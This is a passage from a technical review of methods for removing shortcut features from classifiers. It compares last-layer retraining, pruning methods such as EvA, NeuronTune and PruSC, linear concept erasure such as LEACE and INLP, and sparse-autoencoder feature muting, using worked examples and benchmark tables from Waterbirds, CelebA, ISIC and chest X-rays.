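Cancelling the background completely lowers accuracy by 17 points compared with having a clean neuron. It also gives lower accuracy in every group than using z2 alone, although z2 responds to the background. A classifier fitted for accuracy on balanced data therefore gains nothing from cancelling the spurious part completely, and mixing can lower accuracy even when the features are perfectly separable by direction. This may partly explain why, on Dominoes, predictions after retraining still depended more on the digit than those of a network trained with uninformative digits.

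The loss in accuracy seems to be small on Waterbirds when the network starts from ImageNet weights. Retraining the last layer reached 92.9% accuracy in the worst group, while a network trained on balanced backgrounds from the start reached 91.9% in a separate experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues. On Colored MNIST, the loss grew with the strength of the correlation, from about 3 points when 95% of training digits had the usual colour to 14 points at 99.5%.

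Noise from fitting too few images can't explain every shortfall. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on over a million stylised images, whose textures no longer indicate the object. On test images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on the stylised images gave 81.4%. The frozen layers may represent shape too weakly, or mix it too closely with texture, for new last-layer weights to help much.

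Networks may also lose some of the core information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes in their later layers. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Simple and real data

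The better explanation probably depends on the data. In the Boolean tasks, retraining can switch off the spurious neurons. In image classifiers, the evidence moderately favours recombination. Retraining barely changes the mean spurious score, and Chew and Wang found that most pooled neurons in their Dominoes network were mixed, so retraining had few clean ones to select. Darbinyan and colleagues' results for DINOv2 also show that a linear change of axes can separate bird from background where selecting neurons doesn't help.

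In real networks, retraining may well do some of both, giving more weight to neurons that respond mainly to the core feature and cancelling part of the remaining background effect. A direct test would swap the background in each image and multiply the change in each neuron's activation by its new weight. If two neurons contribute 0.05 each, retraining has largely removed the background's effect through each neuron. If they contribute 0.8 and −0.7, it has made most of the effect cancel out. The total is 0.1 in both cases, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

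## Can a shortcut be removed by pruning neurons or weights?

Last-layer retraining chooses weights that improve accuracy on balanced data, regardless of what the neurons respond to. Pruning targets the shortcut more directly by deleting the neurons or weights that carry it, so how well it works depends on what else they carry.

### Deleting the neurons that focus on the patch

Le and colleagues (2025) tried the simplest version of pruning on a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC. They scored each neuron by the average share of its highlighted region that lay on the colour patch, then set the last-layer weights to zero for every neuron scoring above 0.7. They did this with and without refitting the last layer on group-balanced data.

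| Accuracy (%) | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, inserted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92 | 99 | 57 | 37 |
| Neurons pruned | 90 | 100 | 59 | 40 |
| Last layer refitted | 81 | 99 | 75 | 51 |
| Neurons pruned and last layer refitted | 81 | 99 | 77 | 56 |

Pruning raised worst-group accuracy by 3 points without refitting and by 5 with it. Accuracy on malignant images without a patch also rose by 2 points each time, so the patch's effect on malignant images shrank only from 20 to 19 points without refitting and from 24 to 21 with it. Refitting alone raised worst-group accuracy more than pruning did, and the DFR procedure reached 71% on the same task without using the scores.

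Mixed neurons would explain why pruning had so little effect. Suppose ten neurons above the threshold each add 0.1 to the benign score when a patch is present, and 300 neurons below it each add 0.02. The patch adds 7 in total, and deleting the ten most spurious neurons removes only 1 of that. A lower threshold would remove more of the patch's effect, but many of the extra neurons deleted would also respond to the lesion. Le and colleagues conclude that they can find some critical neurons but not a complete set, because they don't know how the neurons interact.

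The experiment also needs a control that deletes the same number of random neurons, which Le and colleagues do not report. Any deletion can shift the balance between the two class scores, raising accuracy on one group while lowering it on another. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed random attention heads from CLIP, the best of five draws raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points in one model. The random neurons should also have last-layer weights similar in size to those of the neurons they replace, because deleting a neuron with a tiny weight has almost no effect. If these random deletions also gained 3 points, choosing neurons by their spurious scores would have added nothing.

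Darbinyan and colleagues did use rotated coordinates as a control when they selected neurons on Waterbirds. They too concluded that removing spurious features is not straightforward, even when those features are fully known, because the representations are entangled.

### Choosing neurons from their activations

The spurious score requires a map of the shortcut in each image. Two methods from 2025 instead choose neurons by their activations, delete them and refit the last layer.

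*Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) presents a method called EvA. For each class, EvA measures how much the distribution of each neuron's activations differs between the training set and a balanced set. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. EvA then sets the class's weights to zero for the neurons that differ most and refits the remaining weights on the balanced data.

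This ranking depends only on how strongly a neuron responds to the shortcut, regardless of how much core information it carries. Take a neuron z = a × c + b × s, where c is again +1 or −1 for the bird and s is +1 or −1 for the background. Among waterbirds, c is fixed. The share of images with water falls from 95% in training to 50% in the balanced set, so 45% of the values must move by 2|b|, which gives a distance of 0.9|b| for any a. EvA would therefore delete 3c + 0.5s before 0.4s, although the first neuron responds mostly to the bird and the second only to the background.

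A second version, EvA-E, needs no balanced data. At its default setting it ranks neurons by the average of

−(predicted probability of the class) × (weight for the class) × (activation)

over the class's training images, and deletes those with the lowest values. These are the neurons that contribute most to confident predictions. He and colleagues assume that spurious features are easier to learn and so produce more confidence. In a network that relied mainly on birds, the same rule would delete the best bird detectors.

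EvA-E raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 81.3%. With balanced data, EvA reached 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary last-layer retraining. On CelebA, the two methods differed by only 0.4 points in average group accuracy. The largest advantage, 6.2 points, was on BAR, a set of photographs of six human activities with typical backgrounds.

He and colleagues also tested EvA on coloured digits, where the colour matched the label in every training image. When they tuned it to recognise digits, it got 97.3% of digits right, and its predictions matched the colour 51.5% of the time. Colour and digit were unrelated in the test set, so any accurate digit classifier would match the colour about half the time, even if its neurons still contained the colour. The result therefore doesn't show whether EvA erased the colour, although they take it as a sign that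 it did.

### Choosing neurons from the network's mistakes

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, use the network's own errors and need no group labels. For each neuron and class, they calculate

δ = (median activation on misclassified images) − (median activation on correctly classified images).

If a neuron's δ is above zero for any class, they set that neuron to zero for all classes and refit the last layer on class-balanced data. They don't claim that these neurons are purely spurious, and accept that neurons generally mix spurious and core features.

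They tested a ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting without suppression | 82.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Suppression, neurons chosen on held-out data | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |
| Suppression, neurons chosen on training data | 78.0 | 58.5 | 42.0 | 80.0 |

The CelebA result is the most convincing because suppression gained 29 points even though the held-out images are about as skewed as the training images. Waterbirds' held-out images are balanced, which gives the method extra help. The comparison lacks a control that suppresses the same number of random neurons, though a gain that large would be surprising from random deletion.

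Choosing neurons using the training data worked much worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network had memorised patterns in those images. If so, its few remaining errors on them would be weak evidence about the shortcut.

Deleting a neuron for every class because it was flagged for one risks removing a core feature of another. Zheng and colleagues argue that a neuron flagged for one class can't be a core feature of another, but this seems too strong. For example, a network may mistake some landbirds for waterbirds because they have long necks. A neuron that detects long necks would then be more active on misclassified landbirds than on other landbirds, so the method would delete it, even though it helps to identify waterbirds. Singla and colleagues' mountain neuron raises the same problem, since it is spurious for marmots but core for volcanoes. EvA avoids this problem by deleting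 weights separately for each class. On BAR, He and colleagues found that pairs of classes shared few of the deleted neurons, and that the class-specific version was more accurate than one that ignored class.

### How much to delete

As a method deletes more of a network, worst-group accuracy usually rises and then falls. On Waterbirds, it rose gradually until EvA had erased about 60% of the weights, or EvA-E about 50%, and then dropped steeply. He et al. suggest that erasing more than this removes core features.

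If neurons are mixed, however, even the first deletion removes some of the core feature. Suppose five neurons in a layer compute c + 0.2s and five compute 0.5c + 0.5s, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The classifier sums the neurons that remain. Deleting the more spurious neurons first gives these results:

| Neurons kept | Core signal | Spurious signal | Accuracy on usual backgrounds | Accuracy on unusual backgrounds |
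|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 100.0% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 88.5% | 78.8% |

Deleting the first five neurons removes a third of the core signal but most of the spurious signal, so accuracy on unusual backgrounds improves. The remaining neurons all have the same mixture of the two signals, so deleting more of them only makes the total noisier. Accuracy can therefore peak even if the deleted neurons carried some core signal and the remaining ones still carry some spurious signal. The best amount to delete therefore depends on the network and the data, and finding it requires some measure of accuracy in the minority groups.

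Weakening neurons instead of deleting them doesn't avoid the trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy. In a CelebA experiment, Zheng and colleagues multiplied the flagged neurons' activations by a fixed factor before refitting the last layer. Deleting the neurons (a factor of zero) raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 87.3% but lowered average accuracy from 93.9% to 90.3%. Reducing them to 20% of their activation left worst-group accuracy at 71.5%, no better than leaving them alone. The refitted classifier can undo this reduction by making each neuron's weight five times larger, but it can't restore a neuron that is always zero.

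### Learning which weights to keep

Pruning individual weights is more precise than pruning whole neurons. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(0.8 × beak + 0.6 × ripples). Deleting the neuron removes both features, but deleting only the second weight leaves a beak detector. A network has far too many weights to test one at a time, so researchers train a mask that marks which ones to keep:

1. Freeze the trained weights and give each one an adjustable score for how likely the mask is to keep it.
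2. Turn the scores into a mask of zeros and ones, with some randomness, and multiply each weight by its mask value.
3. Run training images through the masked network, and adjust only the scores to lower the classification loss plus a penalty on keeping weights.
4. Fix the mask when training ends. The weights it keeps form the subnetwork.

The penalty removes weights that do little to lower the loss, so the choice of images in step 3 largely determines which features survive. Csordás and colleagues used such masks in 2020 to look for parts of a network that serve particular functions. Zhang and colleagues (2021, not the group behind *Feature Contamination*) then used them to show that biased networks contain subnetworks less susceptible to spurious features. According to *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022), that approach needed enough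 images known to contradict the shortcut.

Park and colleagues explain why with a linear classifier that has one core input, which always equals the label, and several spurious inputs, each of which matches the label with probability p. Let α[i] be the weight on spurious input i divided by the core weight. Let k_c and k[i] be the probabilities that the mask keeps the core weight and spurious weight i. They prove that

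training error ≤ 2 exp( −2 (k_c + (2p − 1) Σ α[i] k[i])² / (1 + 4 Σ α[i]²) ).

Suppose there are four spurious inputs, each with half the core weight, and p = 0.95. The squared term is 7.84 if the mask keeps every weight and 1 if it keeps only the core weight. Keeping the spurious weights therefore lowers the bound on the training error. In balanced data, p is 0.5, so the spurious term is zero and keeping those weights no longer lowers the bound.

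The theorem compares upper bounds on error, not actual errors. A mask that keeps only the core weight makes no mistakes in this setting, yet it has the same bound on balanced data as a mask that keeps every weight. The result explains why skewed data make a mask less likely to drop the shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much harm this does.

Park and colleagues don't need group labels to find images that contradict the shortcut. They train another network that relies on the shortcut and treat the training images it gets wrong as counterexamples. They give these images more weight when training the pruning mask, and add a loss term that brings their activations closer to those of other images in the same class. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 99.5% of training images, their method, DCWP, reached 93.4% accuracy on unbiased test data, compared with 86.7% for the next-best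 method.

### Masks that break up spurious clusters

A network that fits its training data almost perfectly misclassifies few images, so its errors are of little help in finding counterexamples to a shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, look for counterexamples in the penultimate layer instead. Their method, PruSC, sorts the training images into eight clusters by their activations in that layer. If at least 90% of a cluster's images belong to one class, PruSC treats the rest as likely counterexamples. It then builds a class-balanced set from all the likely counterexamples and an even sample from the other suitable clusters. This set usually contains about 10% of the training data.

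It then trains the mask with an extra contrastive loss. For each image, the loss rewards similarity to images of the same class in other clusters and penalises similarity to images in its own cluster. If z holds the image's activations, and z⁺ and z⁻ are one image of each kind, the loss is

−log( exp(z · z⁺) / (exp(z · z⁺) + exp(z · z⁻)) ),

leaving out a scaling constant. If the similarities are 1 and 3, the loss is 2.13. A mask that reverses them lowers it to 0.13. On ISIC, benign images with and without patches should fall into different clusters, so the loss favours a mask that makes them look alike. This would explain how PruSC can reduce the patch's influence without seeing a malignant image with a patch.

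After fixing the mask, PruSC fine-tunes the remaining weights on the balanced set for a few epochs, so the final network is not just a subset of the original weights. This fine-tuning matters a great deal. Le and colleagues evaluated the stages separately on CelebA.

| Treatment of the network | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.5 |
| PruSC's mask, no fine-tuning | 43.7 |
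| Fine-tuning without a mask | 78.9 |
| Mask without the contrastive loss, then fine-tuning | 41.8 |
| PruSC's mask, then fine-tuning | 89.6 |

Le and colleagues claim that a trained network already contains a subnetwork that uses only core features, but without fine-tuning, the subnetwork they found did slightly worse than the full network. The choice of weights still clearly matters, since the two masks led to very different results after fine-tuning on the same data. Perhaps PruSC's mask removes much of the shortcut from the penultimate layer, but the old classifier doesn't suit the new activations. Refitting only the last layer after masking would test this, but their ablation doesn't include that combination.

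They also compared methods using a ResNet-50.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.7 | 34.4 | 74.9 |
| DCWP | 73.2 | 45.1 | 66.4 |
| Last layer refitted on PruSC's data | 67.7 | 48.8 | 75.5 |
| PruSC | 89.7 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Last-layer retraining on group-balanced data | 88.3 | 77.7 | 91.5 |

PruSC beat the other methods that used no group labels on all three datasets. It came close to last-layer retraining with group labels on two of them, but fell 9 points short on Waterbirds. DCWP reduced performance on the worst group in Waterbirds, perhaps because the original network made few errors that could serve as counterexamples. Le and colleagues had to use earlier versions of the network, saved during training, to get enough of them.

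In the 2025 study, pruning a ResNet-18 with PruSC raised its worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 37% to 73% and lowered its neurons' mean spurious score from 0.40 to 0.18. PruSC removed 48% of all weights and 65% of those in the last layer. The drop in the mean score suggests that PruSC changes the neurons themselves, unlike DFR, which reached similar accuracy with almost no change in that score.

The fall to 0.18 may overstate that change, because a neuron with an empty heatmap scores zero. If pruning silenced 55% of the neurons and left the others at an average of 0.40, the mean would also be 0.18, even if no active neuron had become less sensitive to the patch. Counting silent neurons separately would show whether this happened.

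### Masks trained without one group

Le and colleagues also used masks to test whether separate subnetworks handle the patch and the lesion. They froze the ResNet-18 trained on all the ISIC data and trained two masks, leaving one group of benign images out of each mask's training data. Each mask removed 80% of the weights. The figures below come from their bar chart.

| Accuracy (%) | Full network | Mask trained without patch-free benign images | Mask trained without patch images |
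|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92 | 18 | 93 |
| Benign, patch | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Malignant, no patch | 57 | 87 | 49 |
| Malignant, inserted patch | 37 | 62 | 45 |

When the mask was learned without patch-free benign images, accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%. Every remaining benign image had a patch and no malignant image did, so the patch alone was enough to separate the classes, and little information about lesions was needed. The resulting subnetwork labelled 82% of patch-free benign images and 87% of patch-free malignant images as malignant, so it could barely tell the two kinds of lesion apart. This weakens Le and colleagues' conclusion that the mask removed a separate component for benign features.

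If this subnetwork had used only the presence of a patch, it should have labelled nearly all malignant images with a patch as benign, but it classified 62% of them correctly, more than the full network did. It may have detected a difference between real and inserted patches, a problem that could also affect last-layer retraining on ISIC. Lesion information seems a less likely explanation, since it helped so little on patch-free images. Either way, the experiment is some evidence for separation, because the weights that detect patches could keep working after the subnetwork had lost most of its ability to distinguish lesions.

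The other mask is closer to a repair. Its training data contained no patches, so training did not favour keeping weights that only detect them. The patch's effect on malignant images fell from 20 to 4 points, and its effect on benign images disappeared. Accuracy on malignant images without a patch also fell, from 57% to 49%. Le and colleagues infer that the component detecting patches also contains information needed to recognise cancer.

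That inference depends on a number the paper reports inconsistently. The chart gives 93% for both benign groups, but the text gives 99%. The chart is probably right, since it labels each bar separately. The text gives "approximately 49%" for both malignant groups, while the chart shows 49% and 45%. If the benign figure is 93%, average accuracy across the two classes in patch-free images fell from 74.5% to 71%, so the subnetwork lost some ability to distinguish lesions. If it is 99%, the average fell only to 74%, and most of the drop in malignant accuracy could come from a greater tendency to classify lesions as benign.

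Even if the loss is real, shared weights might not be the cause. Removing 80% of a network's weights is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat no matter what data the mask was trained on, and PruSC's accuracy on CelebA fell when it pruned more than 70%. The missing control is a mask that also removes 80% of the weights but is trained on all three groups. If its accuracy on patch-free malignant images also fell to about 49%, the loss would come from heavy pruning rather than from removing the patch.

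### Pruning vision transformers

The evidence on vision transformers is much more limited. NeuronTune's gains with BERT show that suppressing neurons can help a text transformer. In CLIP's vision transformer, Joseph and colleagues suppressed sparse autoencoder features, which are directions rather than neurons. One layer at a time, they zeroed every feature whose average activation was higher by a chosen margin on images with the spurious attribute. A smaller margin removes more features, so they had to weigh gains in the worst group against harm to the other groups, much as when suppressing neurons.

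Le and colleagues did not repeat the group-mask experiment on ViT-B/16, saying they lacked an equivalent technique for transformers. But the mask procedure scores each weight and doesn't depend on convolutions, so researchers could apply it to a transformer's attention and MLP weights. It could also be more informative there than deleting neurons, because a mask can cut connections inside the network even when no neuron in the last layer responds only to the patch.

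## Can a shortcut be removed by erasing a direction or editing a concept?

Deleting a mixed neuron removes information about both the bird and the background. Erasing a direction can be more selective. Suppose one neuron contains c and another contains c + s, where c and s are again +1 or −1 for the bird and the background. Pruning can remove the background only by deleting the second neuron, but subtracting s from that neuron leaves c in both. The right direction is hard to find because, on skewed data, anything that predicts the background also tends to predict the bird.

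### Linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out what an edit must do to hide a concept from every linear classifier. They proved that these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess does.
- The average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every neuron has zero covariance with the concept.

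Equal averages are enough because, under the usual losses, a linear classifier does no better on individual images than it would if each image were replaced by its class average. If the class averages are equal, the classifier can do no better than guess without seeing the image.

Many edits meet these conditions. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance. For an activation vector z with mean μ, it computes

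r(z) = z − W⁺ P W (z − μ).

W whitens the activations so that every direction has the same variance, P keeps only their component along the direction that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a concept with two values, subtracting the result from the activations removes one dimension.

Whitening lets LEACE use information from other neurons. For the neurons c and c + s on group-balanced data, an ordinary perpendicular projection sets the second neuron to zero, a mean-square change of 2. LEACE turns c + s into c, a mean-square change of only 1. Belrose and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that perpendicular projections remove more than they need to.

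### Erasure on correlated data

Now take the most favourable kind of storage, in which one neuron contains only c and another only s. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. LEACE sets the background neuron to zero, but it also has to remove the covariance between the bird neuron and the background. That leaves the bird neuron with

c − ρs, which has a variance of 1 − ρ².

When bird and background match in 95% of images, ρ is 0.9 and the remaining variance is only 0.19. The remainder also depends on the background, with the opposite sign. The accuracies below assume that the bird neuron has independent, bell-shaped noise with a variance of 1 and the classifier's cutoff is zero.

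| Group | Bird signal before | Bird signal after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0.1 | 84% | 54% |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 1.9 | 84% | 97% |
| Landbird on water | −1 | −1.9 | 84% | 97% |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −0.1 | 84% | 54% |

Erasure has turned the majority groups into the worst groups. Refitting the last layer can't repair this, because every linear score now has zero covariance with s on the skewed data. Any score that weights c by a must therefore weight s by −0.9a.

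On group-balanced data, ρ is zero, so LEACE removes the background neuron and leaves c intact. The network is the same in both cases, so the damage comes entirely from the data used to fit the eraser. A failed erasure is therefore poor evidence that a network stores two features together. The supervised linear autoencoder of Darbinyan and colleagues needed balanced groups for the same reason. Because LEACE uses only averages and covariances, one could instead weight the images so that the groups count equally, though on Waterbirds the estimates for one group would then come from 56 images.

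The goal itself is the problem, because even if a network recognised only birds, a classifier could use its features to guess the background correctly for 95% of the skewed images. Making the background unpredictable on those images therefore requires removing information about the bird.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind EvA) proves a general version of this. Let β be the probability of the positive class when the shortcut is present minus its probability when the shortcut is absent. Let d be the average score of the positive class minus that of the negative class, and suppose d is the same with and without the shortcut. After erasure, the shortcut must shift the average score within each class by −βd. In the bird example, β is 0.9 and d is 2, so water shifts the score by −1.8, as the table shows for landbirds.

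The test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to erase was a known shortcut, the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. The activations came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on unlabeled chest X-rays. The table gives the probability that a linear classifier scores a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above a random X-ray without one, so 0.5 is chance. In the last two rows, the X-rays without a pneumothorax also have no tube.

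| Pneumothorax cases | Unchanged | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| With a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

A tube made a pneumothorax easier to detect before LEACE erasure but much harder to detect afterward, as the theory predicts. A small nonlinear network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, far less than a linear classifier's, so LEACE had made much of the diagnostic information unusable by linear classifiers without destroying it.

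### Erasing within each class

The last column of the table shows He and colleagues' proposed repair. Their version of LEACE removes the difference between X-rays with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis, and leaves the difference between diagnoses alone. Among waterbirds, c is constant, so LEACE can remove only s. In the noiseless bird example, the first neuron stays at c and the second becomes 0.9c, even though the data are skewed.

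On the X-rays, this avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused. The method needs examples of every group, and only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit it showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. The advantage also depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, most of them weakly correlated, the improvement over LEACE came mainly from the most correlated third. The overall improvement wasn't statistically significant once He and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

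SPLINCE, a 2025 method by Holstege and others, tries to protect the task by keeping the activations' covariance with the task label unchanged while removing all covariance with the unwanted concept. In the noiseless bird example, it would multiply c − 0.9s by about 5.3, which restores the strength of the bird signal but not its independence from the background. Holstege and colleagues explain that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if the last layer is refitted without a penalty on large weights. On the X-rays, the two differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE may still help when the old classifier stays in place or the refit includes a penalty.

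### Concept vectors

Many editing methods start from a concept activation vector, the direction that a linear classifier uses to predict a concept from a layer's activations. On skewed data, this direction can also respond to other concepts. Suppose the bird neuron and the background neuron each have independent noise of variance 1. At ρ = 0.9, the best linear predictor of the background gives the background neuron a weight of 0.37 and the bird neuron a weight of 0.28, because the bird neuron helps predict the background when the background neuron is noisy. On balanced data, the bird neuron's weight is zero.

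Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a concept classifier can be contaminated by task features even when the concept has its own coordinates and those coordinates predict it perfectly. Their proof covers classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the task features also happen to separate those examples, giving the task features some weight moves the boundary further from them, so the classifier uses these features even though they don't improve its accuracy.

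The consequences can be severe for iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method fits a classifier for the concept, removes the direction of the classifier's weights, and repeats until the concept can no longer be predicted. If the first classifier gives the bird and background neurons weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the projection changes the bird neuron's activation from c to 0.64c − 0.48s, where s is the background neuron's activation. A classifier that used only the bird neuron now responds to the background as well. Later steps can remove what is left of both features.

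To test this, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to text classifiers that had never used the concept, because it didn't vary in their training data. Removing only the concept should not have affected these classifiers. But INLP reduced them to guessing on sentence pairs, with negation words as the concept, at every level of correlation above zero. On an artificial text task it did so at every level, including zero, and faster when the correlation was higher.

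Stopping INLP early did not prevent it from introducing a shortcut into a classifier that didn't have one. In one version of the artificial task, the concept matched the label 80% of the time. By the step at which accuracy started to fall, changing the concept in the text shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Holstege and colleagues designed their 2023 method to avoid this contamination. It fits classifiers for both concepts at right angles to each other, removes the core direction from a working copy of the activations, and refits. It repeats this until it finds no more core directions, so the spurious direction it finally accepts contains little of the core feature. Statistical tests must also show that this direction predicts the spurious label better than guessing, and better than it predicts the core label.

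They tested the method on artificial data with two correlated features in separate coordinates, similar to the bird example, and then measured what remained on uncorrelated data. Their method preserved the core feature, while LEACE, INLP and a third eraser removed part of it. LEACE also left information about the spurious feature behind, as expected if the remainder is c − ρs.

The same pattern appeared in a real network on Waterbirds, where the three other erasers did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. In one image, a network edited with INLP misclassified a waterbird as a landbird because of the water behind it. Their own method also lost accuracy as the correlation rose, though less than the others. They suspect that a stronger correlation makes it more sensitive to estimation noise.

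Two later methods address the same problem for concept vectors. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva et al., 2024) suppresses a concept only for inputs that meet some condition, such as containing the artefact. This spares other inputs, but a contaminated vector would still harm the ones it is applied to. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari et al., 2025) adjusts the vectors by penalising overlap between vectors for different concepts. Like Holstege and colleagues' method, this favours right angles between concepts, but a network may not store them that way.

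### Muting sparse autoencoder features

Concept vectors require someone to choose the concept before looking for its direction. A sparse autoencoder first learns a large set of directions without labels, and a researcher then decides which ones to remove. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to the penultimate layer of two convolutional networks:

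1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the training images' activations, with a penalty on the total activation of its features.
2. Calculate how strongly each feature's activation correlates with the presence of the shortcut in a small labelled set.
3. Set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero.
4. Turn the remaining features back into neuron activations and pass them to the original classifier, without refitting it.

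The table compares this with last-layer retraining, using 25 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Unchanged | Retraining, 25 per group | Muting, 25 per group | Retraining, 200 per group | Muting, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
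| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 58.9 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

With a ResNet-50, muting came within a point of its best accuracy using only 25 labels per group. Retraining needed 100 per group to match that on Waterbirds, and on ISIC it came close only with 200. This makes sense because muting only has to rank the features, while retraining has to fit a weight for every neuron. Average accuracy across the groups rose from 71.6% to 83.0% on ISIC and from 82.7% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, so muting can't have removed much of the core feature. With AlexNet, an older network, muting helped less and usually did worse than retraining.

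The labelled images contained all four groups in equal numbers, so a feature that tracked the bird would not appear correlated with the background. Ahsan and colleagues also tried using labelled images from only one class, some with the shortcut and some without. Worst-group accuracy with the ResNet-50 on ISIC was still 74.3% with 25 labels per group. Using one class follows the same principle as erasing within each diagnosis, because the class label doesn't vary among benign lesions and so can't distort the correlation.

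Accuracy for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds rose quickly as they muted more features, then stayed roughly level until they had muted over 70%. They interpret the plateau as a stable separation between shortcut and core features. The plateau could also mean that most of the autoencoder's features have little influence on the classifier. Muting random features would help distinguish the two explanations, and passing the activations through the autoencoder without muting anything would show how much of the gain comes from the reconstruction.

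People can also choose which features to remove by inspecting them, which helps when the data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They read the text that activated the features the classifier relied on, then removed the features that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then relied much less on gender and more on profession. This approach requires people to recognise a spurious feature from examples.

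### Editing a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar edit, made to a transformer trained on ImageNet. It covers seven classes with known shortcuts, such as freight cars, which often have graffiti. For each class, the researchers took one image containing the shortcut and traced which sparse autoencoder features in each layer contributed most to the class score. In the freight car image, a "freight car" feature in a late layer drew on separate features for graffiti, containers and wheels in the previous layer. The researchers then removed only the graffiti feature.

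The choice of layer matters because, by the later layer, the network has combined graffiti with the parts of the freight car into a single feature. Removing that feature would also remove information about the car.

They measured how well the class score distinguished images of the class from images that contained only the shortcut. Across the seven classes, this measure rose from 0.854 to 0.904, on the same scale as the X-ray results. A method that searches each class's whole training set reached 0.917, so removing one feature found in one image achieved about four-fifths of that method's gain.

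Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but this is a poor measure of the effect on the edited classes, because seven of 1,000 classes make up only 0.7% of the test images. If all the newly misclassified images belonged to those seven, their accuracy would have fallen by about 14 points.

The study also compared autoencoder features with neurons as units of explanation. Selected features reproduced 94% of the class score on average across selections of different sizes, compared with 61% for neurons selected in the same way. The figures were 85% and 43% for DINOv2, and 82% and 32% for CLIP. This supports the view that transformers organise information along directions more than by neuron. But the result is not specific to spurious features, and the modest gains that Joseph and colleagues got from directions in CLIP show that good directions don't guarantee a good repair.

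### When an autoencoder merges the two features

Training a sparse autoencoder can favour merging a shortcut with the core feature, even though the method is meant to undo superposition. Suppose "waterbird" and "water" each add a vector of length 1 to the activations, at right angles to each other. To rebuild the activations for an image that contains both, an autoencoder with separate features needs a total activation of 2, while one with a single feature pointing midway between them needs only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on total activation therefore favours the merged feature when the two occur together, as they do in most waterbird images.

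Muting that merged feature would remove the waterbird along with the water in the majority group but have little effect on waterbirds on land. The damage would resemble that of linear erasure on skewed data. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al., 2025) found that an autoencoder merges correlated features when it has fewer features than the data contain. A larger autoencoder has more room for separate features, but the calculation above shows that a penalty on activation can still reward merging.

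Using balanced labels to choose which features to mute doesn't prevent merging, because features merge earlier, while the autoencoder is learning them. One could instead train the autoencoder on balanced or more varied images. Ahsan and colleagues' high average accuracy suggests that merging was not a serious problem in their ResNet-50. Merging might explain AlexNet's weaker results, but a poorer autoencoder or weaker bird recognition could explain them equally well.

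### When to edit and what to check

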